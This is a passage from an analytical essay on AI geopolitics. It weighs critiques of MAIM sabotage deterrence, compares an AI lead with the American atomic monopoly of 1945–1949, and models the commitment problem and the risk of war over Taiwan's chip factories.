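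Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice it. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has tested them by shutting down the power grid. This is a fair example of deterrence in general, but rivals might not notice when a research project no longer needs human researchers, as the United States would notice an attack that blacked out its cities. Not knowing whether the line has been crossed is a more serious problem for deterrence than not knowing exactly where it is.

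*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a balance of sabotage threats as a possible default and concludes that it would be stable only if each side had enough visibility into the other's project and enough ability to sabotage it. Both conditions could fail as technology changes. If developers learned to train frontier models across many small sites, for example, each side would find the other's project harder to monitor and harder to sabotage.

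### Is MAIM a threat of preventive war?

Michael Mazarr, whose RAND study of American deterrence found that desperate states are harder to deter, has become one of MAIM's main critics. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal response to a rival's progress. He also doubts that the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

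Hendrycks and Khoja use the word "preemption", which usually means striking an enemy that is about to attack. Sabotaging a project that might give a rival dangerous weapons in a year is closer to prevention. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The worst case is a spiral, described by Arnold, in which each side fears being attacked once it looks close to superintelligence and so has a reason to attack first. More accurate weapons do not make this safer, and better protection for the projects can make it worse. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

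Hendrycks and Khoja respond that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. States would fear a rival's breakthrough, and misread the evidence for one, even if nobody had coined the term. In their view, agreed red lines, gradual steps and inspections would give frightened governments options short of war. Rehman and colleagues had called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe the bid for dominance, and that sabotage is a defensive response to it.

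The fear would exist without MAIM, as its proponents say, but announcing a policy of sabotage would not necessarily make governments less likely to act on that fear. A president who has publicly promised to stop any foreign attempt at recursive AI self-improvement looks weak if he ignores even a doubtful report of one, whereas without that promise he could wait for better evidence. Whether MAIM calms a crisis therefore depends heavily on the inspections and communication that go with it, which are the parts that need the rival's cooperation.

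### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would collect as much information as it could about AI elsewhere, and the United States would keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and accidents. That includes dispersing and protecting data centres, strengthening power grids and hospitals against hackers, and keeping enough means to retaliate that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also takes resilience as the lesson of the Cold War and aims to deter conflict over AI without holding back American progress.

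Mazarr's forecast differs from the one the proposal depends on. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and expects discoveries to need years of testing and manufacture. If so, no single moment would give one country absolute power, and no country would have a good reason to start a war over superintelligence. Serious accidents and terrorist misuse would be more pressing, and sabotaging another country's laboratories would do little to prevent them.

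If a recursion produced a decisive lead within months, Mazarr's plan would look much worse for the country in second place. Protecting American data centres would reassure Americans, but China would lose its means of stopping them and have only an American promise in return. Hendrycks and Khoja fear this kind of closed and protected race. Mazarr allows that leaders may believe in a sudden leap even if none is coming, and relies on retaliation and assurance to restrain them.

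The two plans conflict on how secure American laboratories should be. Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM should not want the laboratories to reach the highest level of security, because China needs to be able to see into them and to hack them instead of bombing them. Mazarr and Anthropic want the laboratories well protected.

### America's own bid for dominance

If applied consistently, MAIM rules out a bid for dominance by anyone, including the United States, so it directly conflicts with part of the case for AI superiority. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei's hope of turning a temporary lead into a lasting one as evidence that companies plan the recursion that would justify sabotage. They write that a rival could consider the pursuit of total dominance through superintelligence an act of war.

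A rival might accept a more modest lead. The democracy in the example could be 18 months ahead, use its models to improve Taiwan's drones, and spend some of its lead on safety without crossing the red line. It would cross the line if it handed AI research over to its AI systems and raced ahead. The rival would have to believe that this was not happening in secret, which again depends on what it can observe.

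Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the United States to keep competing, and their strategy adds export controls and domestic chip production to MAIM. The TIME article that introduced the strategy to the public, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, is more one-sided than the word "mutual" suggests. It describes MAIM as "designed to maintain strategic advantage" and says that the United States must make clear that it will retaliate against rivals' destabilising projects. It accepts that Xi or Putin would respond in kind to an American project, but it advises the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities and surveillance, not to limit its own research.

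A Chinese official who read it could reasonably ask whether America would accept the restraint it wants to impose. Wildeford and Delaney ask Americans the same question. They point out that accepting MAIM would roughly preserve the present balance of power and mean giving up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic, which is much of the reason Amodei wants a lead. They are not sure the United States should agree. Their alternative is to protect American projects, keep rivals guessing about their progress and threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreement on red lines.

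## What the American atomic monopoly achieved, 1945–1949

The United States once held a stronger version of the lead that the essays call for. From the Trinity test of 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, it was the only country with atomic bombs. The monopoly lasted just over four years, about twice as long as the longest AI lead Anthropic hopes for, and during that time the Soviet Union did not have even a weaker version of the weapon. Amodei compares AI with nuclear technology, so it is reasonable to ask how far the monopoly served each of the three aims.

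### A small and slow arsenal

The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the Soviet leadership's behaviour during the American atomic monopoly. Until 1948 only about 30 to 35 bombers could deliver them, and these had to fly from foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. In mid-1948 all the crews combined could prepare two a day, so the year's stockpile of 50 would have taken 25 days. General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late that year and ordered a practice attack, in which half the simulated bombs fell more than three kilometres from their targets.

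American planners did not expect atomic weapons to win a war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes the Harmon Report of 1949, which estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but might make the population more willing to fight. That December, the military chiefs approved a war plan that assumed Soviet forces would overrun Western Europe anyway. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, the Allies would then have had to fight their way back onto the continent, much as they had in 1944.

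### Deterrence in Western Europe

Soviet forces could probably have taken most of Western Europe, but they did not try. In March 1949 the Western powers could muster about ten divisions, while the Soviet Union had 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe and at least 135 more at home. The bomb may not be why the peace held, since few senior American officials thought that Stalin intended to start a war, and the Soviet Union had just lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War. Explaining why a war did not happen means writing what Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, calls "the history that never happened".

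The bomb frightened Soviet leaders. The diplomat Andrei Gromyko recalled that the General Staff "had their heads in their hands" at the thought of 10 or 15 bombs falling on major cities. Stalin worried in 1950 that even a few bombs could destroy Moscow, and he gave air defence a high priority. He was also cautious abroad. When Truman refused him an occupation zone in Japan in August 1945, the Soviet military forbade its ships and aircraft to go near Hokkaido. A Wilson Center article treats intimidation by Hiroshima as the most obvious explanation, though the Soviet Union also lacked an ocean-going navy. In 1946 Stalin dropped his request for a share in controlling the Turkish Straits, and until 1947 he held back the French and Italian Communists.

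Scholars disagree about how much of this caution came from the bomb. Holloway thinks the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more restrained in using force. Others have argued that it hardly affected Soviet decisions, or even that it encouraged Stalin to take risks. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* sides with Holloway and suggests that the last view mistakes stubbornness in negotiations for a willingness to escalate. Gentile points out that American planners in these years were preparing to win a war and had not yet built their policy around deterring one. Any deterrent effect therefore owed little to a deliberate strategy of deterrence.

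Holloway argues that the atomic monopoly also gave the Americans the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. In Kissinger's terms, a capability had strengthened the will to use it, and an AI lead might support a commitment to Taiwan in the same way. But the monopoly was not enough by itself, because Congress still had to approve the treaty.

### The Berlin blockade

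The clearest failure of deterrence came in June 1948, when the Soviet Union, which did not yet have the atomic bomb, cut the land and water routes between western Germany and the western sectors of Berlin. The blockade was an attempt at compellence, since Stalin wanted to stop the United States, Britain and France from creating a West German state.

Stalin imposed the blockade without waiting for the bomb that Soviet scientists were working fast to build. His government thought that the position in Germany was getting worse every month. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov said that losing in Germany would mean having lost the war, and Nikita Khrushchev later called the blockade an "act of survival". As in the numerical example about Taiwan, holding back had come to look worse than acting against poor odds.

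Soviet leaders kept the crisis within narrow limits. They had first tested Western reactions with months of minor harassment, and they prepared no military campaign. When the Western powers began to supply the city by air, Soviet controllers kept working with Western ones at the Berlin Air Safety Center, although jamming radars alone would have badly disrupted the airlift. Food and coal also continued to reach the western sectors from the Soviet zone. In May 1949 Stalin lifted the blockade in return for little more than a meeting of foreign ministers, and the founding of the West German state went ahead.

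The bomb may explain some of this restraint. An attack on the airlift could have led to a war in which Soviet leaders expected the United States to use atomic weapons. But *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, which makes this argument, concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response when making decisions about Berlin. The airlift also left the Soviet Union to fire the first shot, an advantage that did not depend on the bomb. On a generous reading, the monopoly deterred a war but not a blockade, and an AI lead might likewise fail to deter customs inspections around Taiwan.

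In July 1948 Truman sent 60 B-29 bombers to Britain as a nuclear signal. Holloway calls this the most overt use of the bomb in support of foreign policy in those years. But the aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, and Soviet intelligence probably knew it. Soviet leaders already assumed that a war would turn nuclear, so they learned nothing new from the bombers and did not react.

North Korea invaded the South ten months after the American monopoly ended, which provides a rough check on what the monopoly had been deterring. Michael Gordin (2010) thinks the Soviet test was a major motive for the invasion, but admits that the evidence is incomplete without North Korean archives. Holloway gives more weight to the Communist victory in China, and the dates he gives partly support him. On 24 September 1949, nearly four weeks after the test, the Soviet leadership told Kim Il Sung not to attack.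 Stalin changed his mind only in January 1950, when he had enough plutonium for just two more bombs.

### Atomic diplomacy

American officials hoped that the bomb would also make Moscow easier to bargain with. The historian Gar Alperovitz argued that Truman bombed Japan largely to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* calls the argument overstated but says it describes a real motive. Holloway believes that Truman mainly wanted to force Japan to surrender and that influence over Stalin was a secondary reason. Stalin took the bombing as a move against him, and on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he ordered a crash programme to build his own bomb.

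Truman made no explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union. American officials hoped that merely possessing the bomb would give them leverage in negotiations, without anyone mentioning it. Anthropic's claim about leverage rests on a similar hope.

The Soviet Union became less flexible in negotiations. At the foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945, Molotov deliberately took a hard line. Stalin called this policy "tenacity and steadfastness" and feared, as "Goliath's Curse" describes, that giving way would invite further pressure. In a widely publicised interview a year later, he said that atomic bombs "are meant to frighten those with weak nerves". In private he called the bomb a powerful thing and drove his scientists to build one, so his public contempt was a bargaining tactic. American officials could not easily have told from his behaviour in negotiations how much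 the bomb worried him.

The monopoly achieved almost nothing in Eastern Europe, where Washington most wanted change. The Soviet Union had its army there and regarded friendly governments on its border as essential. It conceded a few seats for non-communist ministers in Romania and Bulgaria. In February 1948, while the United States still had the monopoly, Communists took full control of Czechoslovakia.

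#### Iran in 1946

The Soviet withdrawal from northern Iran is the best candidate for a success. Soviet troops had entered during the war and were due to leave by 2 March 1946, but they stayed. Iran took the matter to the United Nations with American support, and the troops had left by May. Truman later said that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, which would make the withdrawal a case of compellence in the full sense, but State Department historians have found no record of one.

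The Soviet withdrawal from Iran has good explanations that do not involve the bomb. The Iranian government had agreed to an oil concession for the Soviet Union, and the dispute at the United Nations embarrassed Moscow. But Iran later broke the oil agreement, and Stalin did not send the troops back. If he had withdrawn them in exchange for oil, something else must explain why he let Iran break the agreement. He may have been wary of the United States, and he may also have thought Iran was not worth the trouble.

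Even if fear of the bomb played a part, the demand was unusually easy to meet. The Soviet Union had already promised to leave by a fixed date, so both sides accepted the same baseline, and complying did not endanger Stalin's rule or his hold on Eastern Europe. A demand that China honour a treaty it had signed might be comparable, unlike a demand that it end AI surveillance.

Holloway concludes that the bomb made the Soviet Union less willing to compromise, because it feared seeming open to intimidation. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko go further, according to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of their book, and argue that the bomb pushed both countries into confrontation. In their account, Truman was at first willing to consider cooperation but found that it would ruin him politically, especially once the public learned of Soviet atomic spies.

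### Secrecy and uranium

The United States also tried to preserve its monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, relied on keeping the project's methods secret and buying up uranium.

Secrecy failed in several ways. Hiroshima showed that a bomb was possible, which American scientists had not known when they started. The American government released the Smyth Report, an official history of the project, on 12 August 1945, and Soviet officials had it translated and widely distributed. Spies provided about 1,000 pages of pertinent material. Their most valuable information was that a plutonium bomb would not work by firing one piece of the metal into another, so designers would have to squeeze the plutonium inwards from all sides. Gordin considers espionage important but less so than people tend to think, because few Soviet scientists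 could see the stolen papers, and the papers gave no scales or formulas. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet project, also had everything checked repeatedly in case it was disinformation.

Denying the Soviet Union uranium worked better. Groves secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo, and uranium became the bottleneck of the Soviet project. The first Soviet test came 20 months after the target date the Soviet government had set in 1946. That figure is a poor measure of Groves's effect, since the target may have been unrealistic and Soviet industry was in ruins, but it suggests a delay of months rather than decades. Uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it. Chip controls may last longer, because advanced chips can't be found by prospecting.

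Gordin draws the general conclusion that controlling information does not work and that governments should control the material instead. For AI, this favours restricting chips over trying to prevent distillation.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States also tried to stop other countries from building atomic weapons through an international agreement. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed international control of atomic energy to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, in words quoted by OSTI, the Energy Department's information office, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, each after a further stage of international control had taken effect.

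Gromyko replied five days later that states should first ban the bomb and only then discuss how to enforce the ban, the reverse of Baruch's order. He also refused to give up the veto. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side changed its position over the next six months. In December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked them.

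The order of inspection and disarmament mattered because whichever side moved first would be exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and the inspectors could have revealed targets for American bombers. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have given up their bombs without being able to check whether Stalin was building his own. According to a 1946 State Department document, nobody had yet found a realistic system of inspection. Molotov publicly condemned Baruch's plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly.

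A fairer offer might not have succeeded either. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses cables between Stalin and Molotov to show that both followed the talks closely, and that Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection after Americans criticised the Soviet position for lacking it. He may only have wanted to look reasonable while his scientists worked on a bomb. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. In 1947 the Soviet Union made a proposal, which the commission rejected. A former adviser to the French delegation, writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), thought it very similar to the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed that treaty only in 1968, when both had large arsenals and there was no longer an American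 monopoly to protect.

### The case for preventive war

Some Americans wanted to destroy the Soviet programme before it could succeed. The board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended that the country revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression", so that it could strike an enemy preparing an atomic attack. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the report to Truman, they bracketed the paragraphs containing this recommendation for his attention and did not argue against them. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, taught officers that destroying an enemy's air power before it could attack was a form of defence.

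Truman's government never adopted a policy of preventive war. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile also cites Americans' strong belief that their country should not strike first, and uncertainty about what would justify an attack. The military case for it was weak too. Fifty bombs could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, and its army might have occupied Western Europe in response, so the United States could have begun the war by losing the allies the bomb was supposed to protect.

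The loudest calls for preventive war came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews spoke of "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace", and soon afterwards the Air Force removed Anderson from his post for recommending preventive war in an interview. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) gave the main argument for such a war, that American atomic superiority would never again be as great. The argument had been stronger in 1946, but the danger seemed remote then. A leading state is most able to attack early, when it has the least evidence that it needs to, and the rival may be able to hit back by the time the evidence is convincing.

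### The Soviet test and the forecasts

Officials who thought the monopoly would last a decade had less reason to consider any of these measures urgent. Gordin collects forecasts of how long it would last in *How Long Until Armageddon?*

| Forecaster | When | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| General Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
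| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | About the end of 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Central Intelligence Agency | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

Eleven months before the first Soviet test, the CIA forecast a probable date that was nearly four years too late. People with more secret information tended to make larger errors. Groves knew how much uranium he controlled and how hard the engineering had been, but he did not foresee that Stalin would force a starving country to fund the bomb. Many others kept predicting "five years" as time passed, without specifying whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile.

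Gordin notes that the forecasters had an easier task than anyone predicting AGI today. They were watching one country try to build one device whose workings they already understood. Using an AI lead for safety work would require much better forecasts than theirs.

The United States detected the Soviet test from radioactive dust and responded by seeking a new lead. Truman announced in January 1950 that the country would build the hydrogen bomb. The United States tested one in November 1952, and the Soviet Union had mastered the same design by November 1955. This second lead lasted three years, a year less than the first.

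### Where the comparison breaks down

Gavin warns that good historians distrust general lessons, and that this disappoints policymakers. A single four-year rivalry can show that a result is possible, but not how often to expect it. AI also differs from the atomic bomb in several relevant ways.

The bombs were few and slow to prepare, so their failure to win concessions does not prove that a larger advantage would also fail. Software can spread through an armed force much faster than assembly crews could prepare bombs. On the other hand, the world had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, while an AI lead would be partial and hard to demonstrate. China also has nuclear weapons, whereas the Soviet Union in 1948 had no comparable way to strike back at American cities.

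The United States and the Soviet Union also traded very little. Washington had nothing like advanced chips to withhold from Soviet industry, and Moscow could not have responded by cutting off minerals that American factories needed. An AI lead may therefore offer economic leverage that Truman lacked, but against a rival far more able to retaliate in kind.

The bomb had no civilian market, so Groves could keep his knowledge secret without losing customers. A State Department document of 1946 warned that a nation producing atomic energy for industry would be a short step from a weapon, but no country had a nuclear power station until the 1950s. American AI companies, by contrast, make money by letting the public use their models. A rival denied AI also loses much of its economic growth along with its weapons, so it has more reason to resist than one denied the bomb, and more to gain from a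 bargain. The United States tried such a bargain with Atoms for Peace, which Amodei cites as a precedent. But President Eisenhower announced it in December 1953, four years after the monopoly had ended, and Gordin judges that it was counterproductive as a way of discouraging other countries from building bombs.

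## Whether one AI lead can serve all three aims

The American atomic monopoly may have deterred a war in Europe, but it won almost no concessions, and buying up uranium delayed the Soviet bomb without preventing it. Amodei and Anthropic nevertheless write about an AI lead as a single asset that would deter attacks, win concessions and hold back a rival's AI. They don't spell out why one lead would do all this, but the argument seems to need four premises:

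1. The same capabilities serve all three aims.
2. A state whose threats are credible for one aim is also credible for the others.
3. Pursuing one aim does not undermine the others.
4. The lead lasts long enough for each.

None of these is obviously false, and someone who rejects one of them may still want a lead for a narrower purpose. But the aims require quite different things.

| Requirement | Deterring an invasion of Taiwan | Compelling a concession | Stopping a rival from building AGI |
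|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Weapons that can sink an invasion fleet | Something the rival wants, or harm it would pay to avoid | Control over chips, or the means to wreck a project |
| Visibility | High, because the rival must see the weapons before it decides | High for the threat, but low for the rival's retreat | Low for sabotage, unimportant for supply denial |
| Credibility | The leading state would fight for someone else | It would carry out the threat, and would stop once the rival complied | Brute force needs none; a threat of sabotage needs a good deal |
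| Assurance | A rival that holds back stays safe | Complying ends the pressure and brings no new demand | Brute force offers none; a threat must promise safety to a rival without AGI |
| Length of lead | As long as the rival could invade | Until the rival complies, then long enough to hold it to the bargain | Until the rival gives up or AGI no longer matters |
| Main escalation risk | A battle at sea grows into a nuclear crisis | A humiliated rival resists and the pressure grows | Either side starts a preventive war |

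### What the lead is a lead in

Bauschard lists a dozen areas in which a country could lead, including test scores, cyber offence, robotics, energy supply and skill at fitting AI into institutions. RAND (2026) likewise divides national competition over AI into five related but distinct races, including those to build AGI, turn AI into military power and adopt it across the economy.

The capabilities in the table depend largely on different kinds of lead. An American company could release a much better model tomorrow, and the US government would still have the same missiles, the same chips to bargain with and the same knowledge of where smuggled chips go.

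Bauschard suggests asking whether an advantage is offensive or defensive, whether it works outside tests, whether it can beat countermeasures and how long it will last. Anthropic's Mythos model does well by some of these criteria, since it has already helped repair real software, but China may match it within months. Mythos could support deterrence by helping keep American ports open in a war over Taiwan, and it could find flaws for saboteurs to use against a Chinese laboratory. It is much less useful for winning concessions, since the United States would be very unlikely to give China the model in return for inspections.

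The best argument that one AI lead can serve all three aims is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Amodei's millions of AI "geniuses" could design drones one week and trace smuggled chips the next. This argument is strong for intellectual work, and a better model would help with all three aims. But each aim also needs things that a model cannot supply by itself, such as missile factories for deterrence or Dutch cooperation for supply denial.

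### Why credibility does not carry over

Between nuclear states, the credibility of a threat depends heavily on what is at issue. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the prize. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war and the weaker side can win if it cares more. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and a far larger economy, yet it has failed to make the Kim family stop developing nuclear weapons.

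An AI lead would make the United States more capable in a conflict without making it care more about what was at stake. Chinese leaders would expect Americans to accept great risks to defend Hawaii, smaller ones to defend Taiwan, and very small ones to get inspectors into a data centre. Evidence that a threat would protect Hawaii is therefore little evidence that one would secure inspections.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) reach a compatible conclusion in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. They argue that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, a country with AGI will not "rule the world". It could win more proxy wars, in which nuclear powers by convention neither use nor threaten nuclear weapons, but it could not safely invade a nuclear rival. They think that if America lost the race, it would find it much harder to use force in places such as the South China Sea but could still defend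 its own territory. By the same reasoning, an American lead would be most useful in a limited war over a third country and least useful for making demands about how China governs itself.

Scholars disagree about how much a country's reputation matters in a crisis. Daryl Press, who studied crises before the Second World War and over Berlin and Cuba for *Calculating Credibility* (2005), found that leaders judged their opponents more by present power and interests than by past behaviour. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found in 2015 that states which had backed down faced more challenges later. Even if reputation does matter, chip controls are a poor way to gain a reputation for fighting. The United States has accepted lost sales for four years to enforce them, which shows that it takes the competition seriously but is weak evidence that it would accept losing ships in a war.

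The controls do make American promises of restraint less credible, because they show Beijing that Washington uses its advantages when it has them. In the same collection, Mueller warns that foreign audiences look for evidence that fits their suspicions, and that a state's actions usually count for more than its words when the two conflict.

### The clash of assurances

Suppose Chinese leaders privately decide never to attack Taiwan. If deterrence works as it should, the decision keeps them safe from American forces, but it does not get them any chips, because the export controls apply regardless of how China behaves towards Taiwan. The coalition of democracies would keep trying to isolate China until it accepted the final bargain, and Western intelligence services might still try to "disrupt and degrade" its government from the inside, as Amodei proposed in January 2026.

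Deterrence involves promising a state safety if it holds back, but supply denial and pressure for regime change continue whatever the state does. If those policies succeed, China's position gets worse every year that it keeps the peace. China may then come to see holding back as worse than attacking, as in the numerical example about Taiwan.

The Cold War is the best evidence that a state can manage this clash. From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, and American presidents openly hoped that communism would collapse. Soviet leaders still did not attack Western Europe, and from the 1970s they signed arms control agreements with the United States. Chinese leaders could likewise resent the chip controls without going to war over them.

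Soviet leaders, however, no longer had to depend on American goodwill for their safety once they had nuclear forces that could survive an American attack. China has the same protection as long as AI cannot find its submarines or disable its launchers, but Amodei raised the possibility that it could when he explained why the United States needs a lead. Goldstein and Salib expect a nuclear state that feared losing its deterrent to take dangerous precautions. It might let more officers order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless somebody keeps cancelling it. Either would increase the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

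The most valuable assurance Washington could offer may therefore be a promise not to use AI against China's nuclear forces. This promise would be compatible with chip controls and the defence of Taiwan. But China would find it very hard to verify, because outsiders cannot tell what a government uses its models for.

Protecting AI projects creates another conflict. Mueller observes that a state cannot maximise both "protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure". He thinks some measures avoid this conflict, such as getting better at identifying who carried out a cyberattack, which helps deter saboteurs without threatening anyone who has not attacked.

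### Spending the lead and keeping it

Amodei wrote in September that his measures, done well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik relays a *Global Times* report. He called those years the time when AI matters most for geopolitics. Three to five years might be long enough to influence who first builds AGI, but Taiwan will need protection for as long as China wants the island and has a fleet. A concession such as inspections must also last after the lead is gone, when China could expel the inspectors with less to fear.

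Using part of a lead for one purpose also leaves less of it for the others. Amodei hopes to slow AI development "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". But if diplomats were pressing for inspections during the two-year slowdown in the earlier example, the lead supporting their demands would shrink from 18 months to six during the talks.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones too close together for anyone to reshape the international order in between. They add that uncertainty about the size and duration of any lead would make a dramatic move less tempting. If they are right, an AI lead is less dangerous than many people fear and less useful than Anthropic hopes.

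If AI improves itself and the lead grows, the lead may last long enough to serve all three aims. But Chinese leaders would then see their disadvantage becoming permanent, which would give them a reason to act before the lead is secure. A lead short enough not to alarm them may be too short to use.

### The commitment problem

Even a sincere assurance can fail, because the state that gives it will be free to break it later. This commitment problem is one of the two main explanations for war in Fearon's 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War destroys things that both sides value, so both should prefer a settlement that reflects their relative strength. They may still fight because one of them cannot bind itself to keep the settlement, or because each has private information about its strength and a reason to bluff. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies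 Fearon's argument to superintelligence.

Suppose a state and its rival have 100 units to divide now and another 100 later. They are equally strong today, so by fighting now the rival would get half of each amount but lose 20 to war damage, for a total of 50 + 50 − 20 = 80. Under peace it would get 50 now but only 10 later, because of the other state's AI lead. That totals 60, so the rival fights.

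Both states could do better than this. Peace would give the leading state 50 now and 90 later, or 140 in all, while war would give it 100 less its own costs, so it would still gain by giving up 20 to avoid war. It could promise the rival 30 later instead of 10, which would make peace worth as much to the rival as war. But by then the leading state would be strong enough to keep 90 and would have no reason to hand over the extra 20. If it instead gave the rival 70 now and 10 later, the rival would still get 80 in all and would not have to trust a promise.

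If the rival would lose 60 by going to war, fighting is worth only 40 to it, and even a peace of shrinking value is better. Such heavy losses are the main reason to expect nuclear states to avoid a war over AI.

The political scientist Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the problem arises from large, rapid shifts in power, because the declining side may need more compensation than the other can give it at once. AGI could create the same shortfall by making the future much richer than the present. Suppose there will be 300 to divide later instead of 100, and the rival can still expect only a tenth of it in peace. With the cost of war back at 20, fighting is worth 50 + 150 − 20 = 180 to the rival, while peace brings only 30 later. The rival would need 150 now to keep the peace, but only 100 is available.

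The rival's decision also depends on what it believes AI will do. In the original example, suppose the rival is unsure whether the AI lead will cut its later share to 10 or leave it at 50. If it puts the probability of the cut at *p*, peace is worth 100 − 40*p* to it, and it fights only if *p* is greater than one half. A government that doubts the grander claims about AGI therefore has less reason to fight than one that believes them, even if both face the same American lead.

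Immediate compensation to China might take the form of chips. But selling chips would also strengthen China's later position, reducing the lead that the compensation was meant to make tolerable. Export controls have the opposite effect and are among the policies that push the rival's later share from 50 towards 10.

### Taiwan's chip factories

The commitment problem could give China a reason to attack Taiwan that has little to do with nationalism. The American lead depends on chip factories in Taiwan, especially TSMC's, and Chinese missiles can reach them.

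Capturing the factories would probably do China little good. They rely on foreign machines, software and chemicals, and on engineers who might leave, and the fighting could easily ruin them. Destroying them would deprive the United States of chips, though China would gain none. In the example, fighting early keeps the other state from pulling ahead and so preserves the rival's later share. China might hope to do the same by destroying America's chip supply.

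Export controls strengthen this motive. When Chinese companies could buy the best chips made in Taiwan, a war would have cut off their supply too. The more of those chips the United States denies them, the less they would lose in a war. Michael McFaul, a political scientist and former American ambassador to Moscow, makes a similar point about trade in general in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*. He argues that China's leaders would have less to lose by invading Taiwan if their country were completely independent of the American economy. He supports limits on technology that threatens American security but opposes complete decoupling.

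The effect of destroying Taiwan's chip factories would also depend on timing. American data centres would keep running on the chips they already had, so an attack would slow the growth of American computing power over several years but would not stop a project that was nearly finished. China would therefore gain most by attacking early, when it had the least evidence that AGI was coming. As TSMC builds up its factories in Arizona, an attack on Taiwan would do less damage to American AI, though Washington might also care less about defending the island.

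Bauschard takes seriously the FP Analytics warning that Beijing might act before an American lead becomes durable, and says an overwhelming lead could look to China "like a closing window". But China claimed Taiwan long before the island made advanced chips, so the chip factories are more likely to affect when China acts than whether it wants the island. An invasion could also fail and endanger the Communist Party's rule, so it is closer to the version of the example in which war costs 60. A partial blockade would be less risky, but it could still force the factories to cut production because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel.

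### How likely is a war over AI?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three ways AGI might lead to preventive war. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same findings.

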